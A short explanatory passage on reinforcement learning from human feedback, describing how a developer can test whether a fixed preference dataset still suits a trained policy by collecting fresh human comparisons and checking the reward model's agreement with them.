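A developer can start with a fixed dataset and test whether it is enough. After training a policy with it, the developer can ask people to compare a few hundred of the policy's outputs, then check how well the reward model predicts their choices. Some drop in accuracy is normal, because good outputs are harder to tell apart. But if people consistently reject the outputs that the reward model scores highest, the old labels no longer provide useful information about this policy, and those rejected outputs are the ones to label next.
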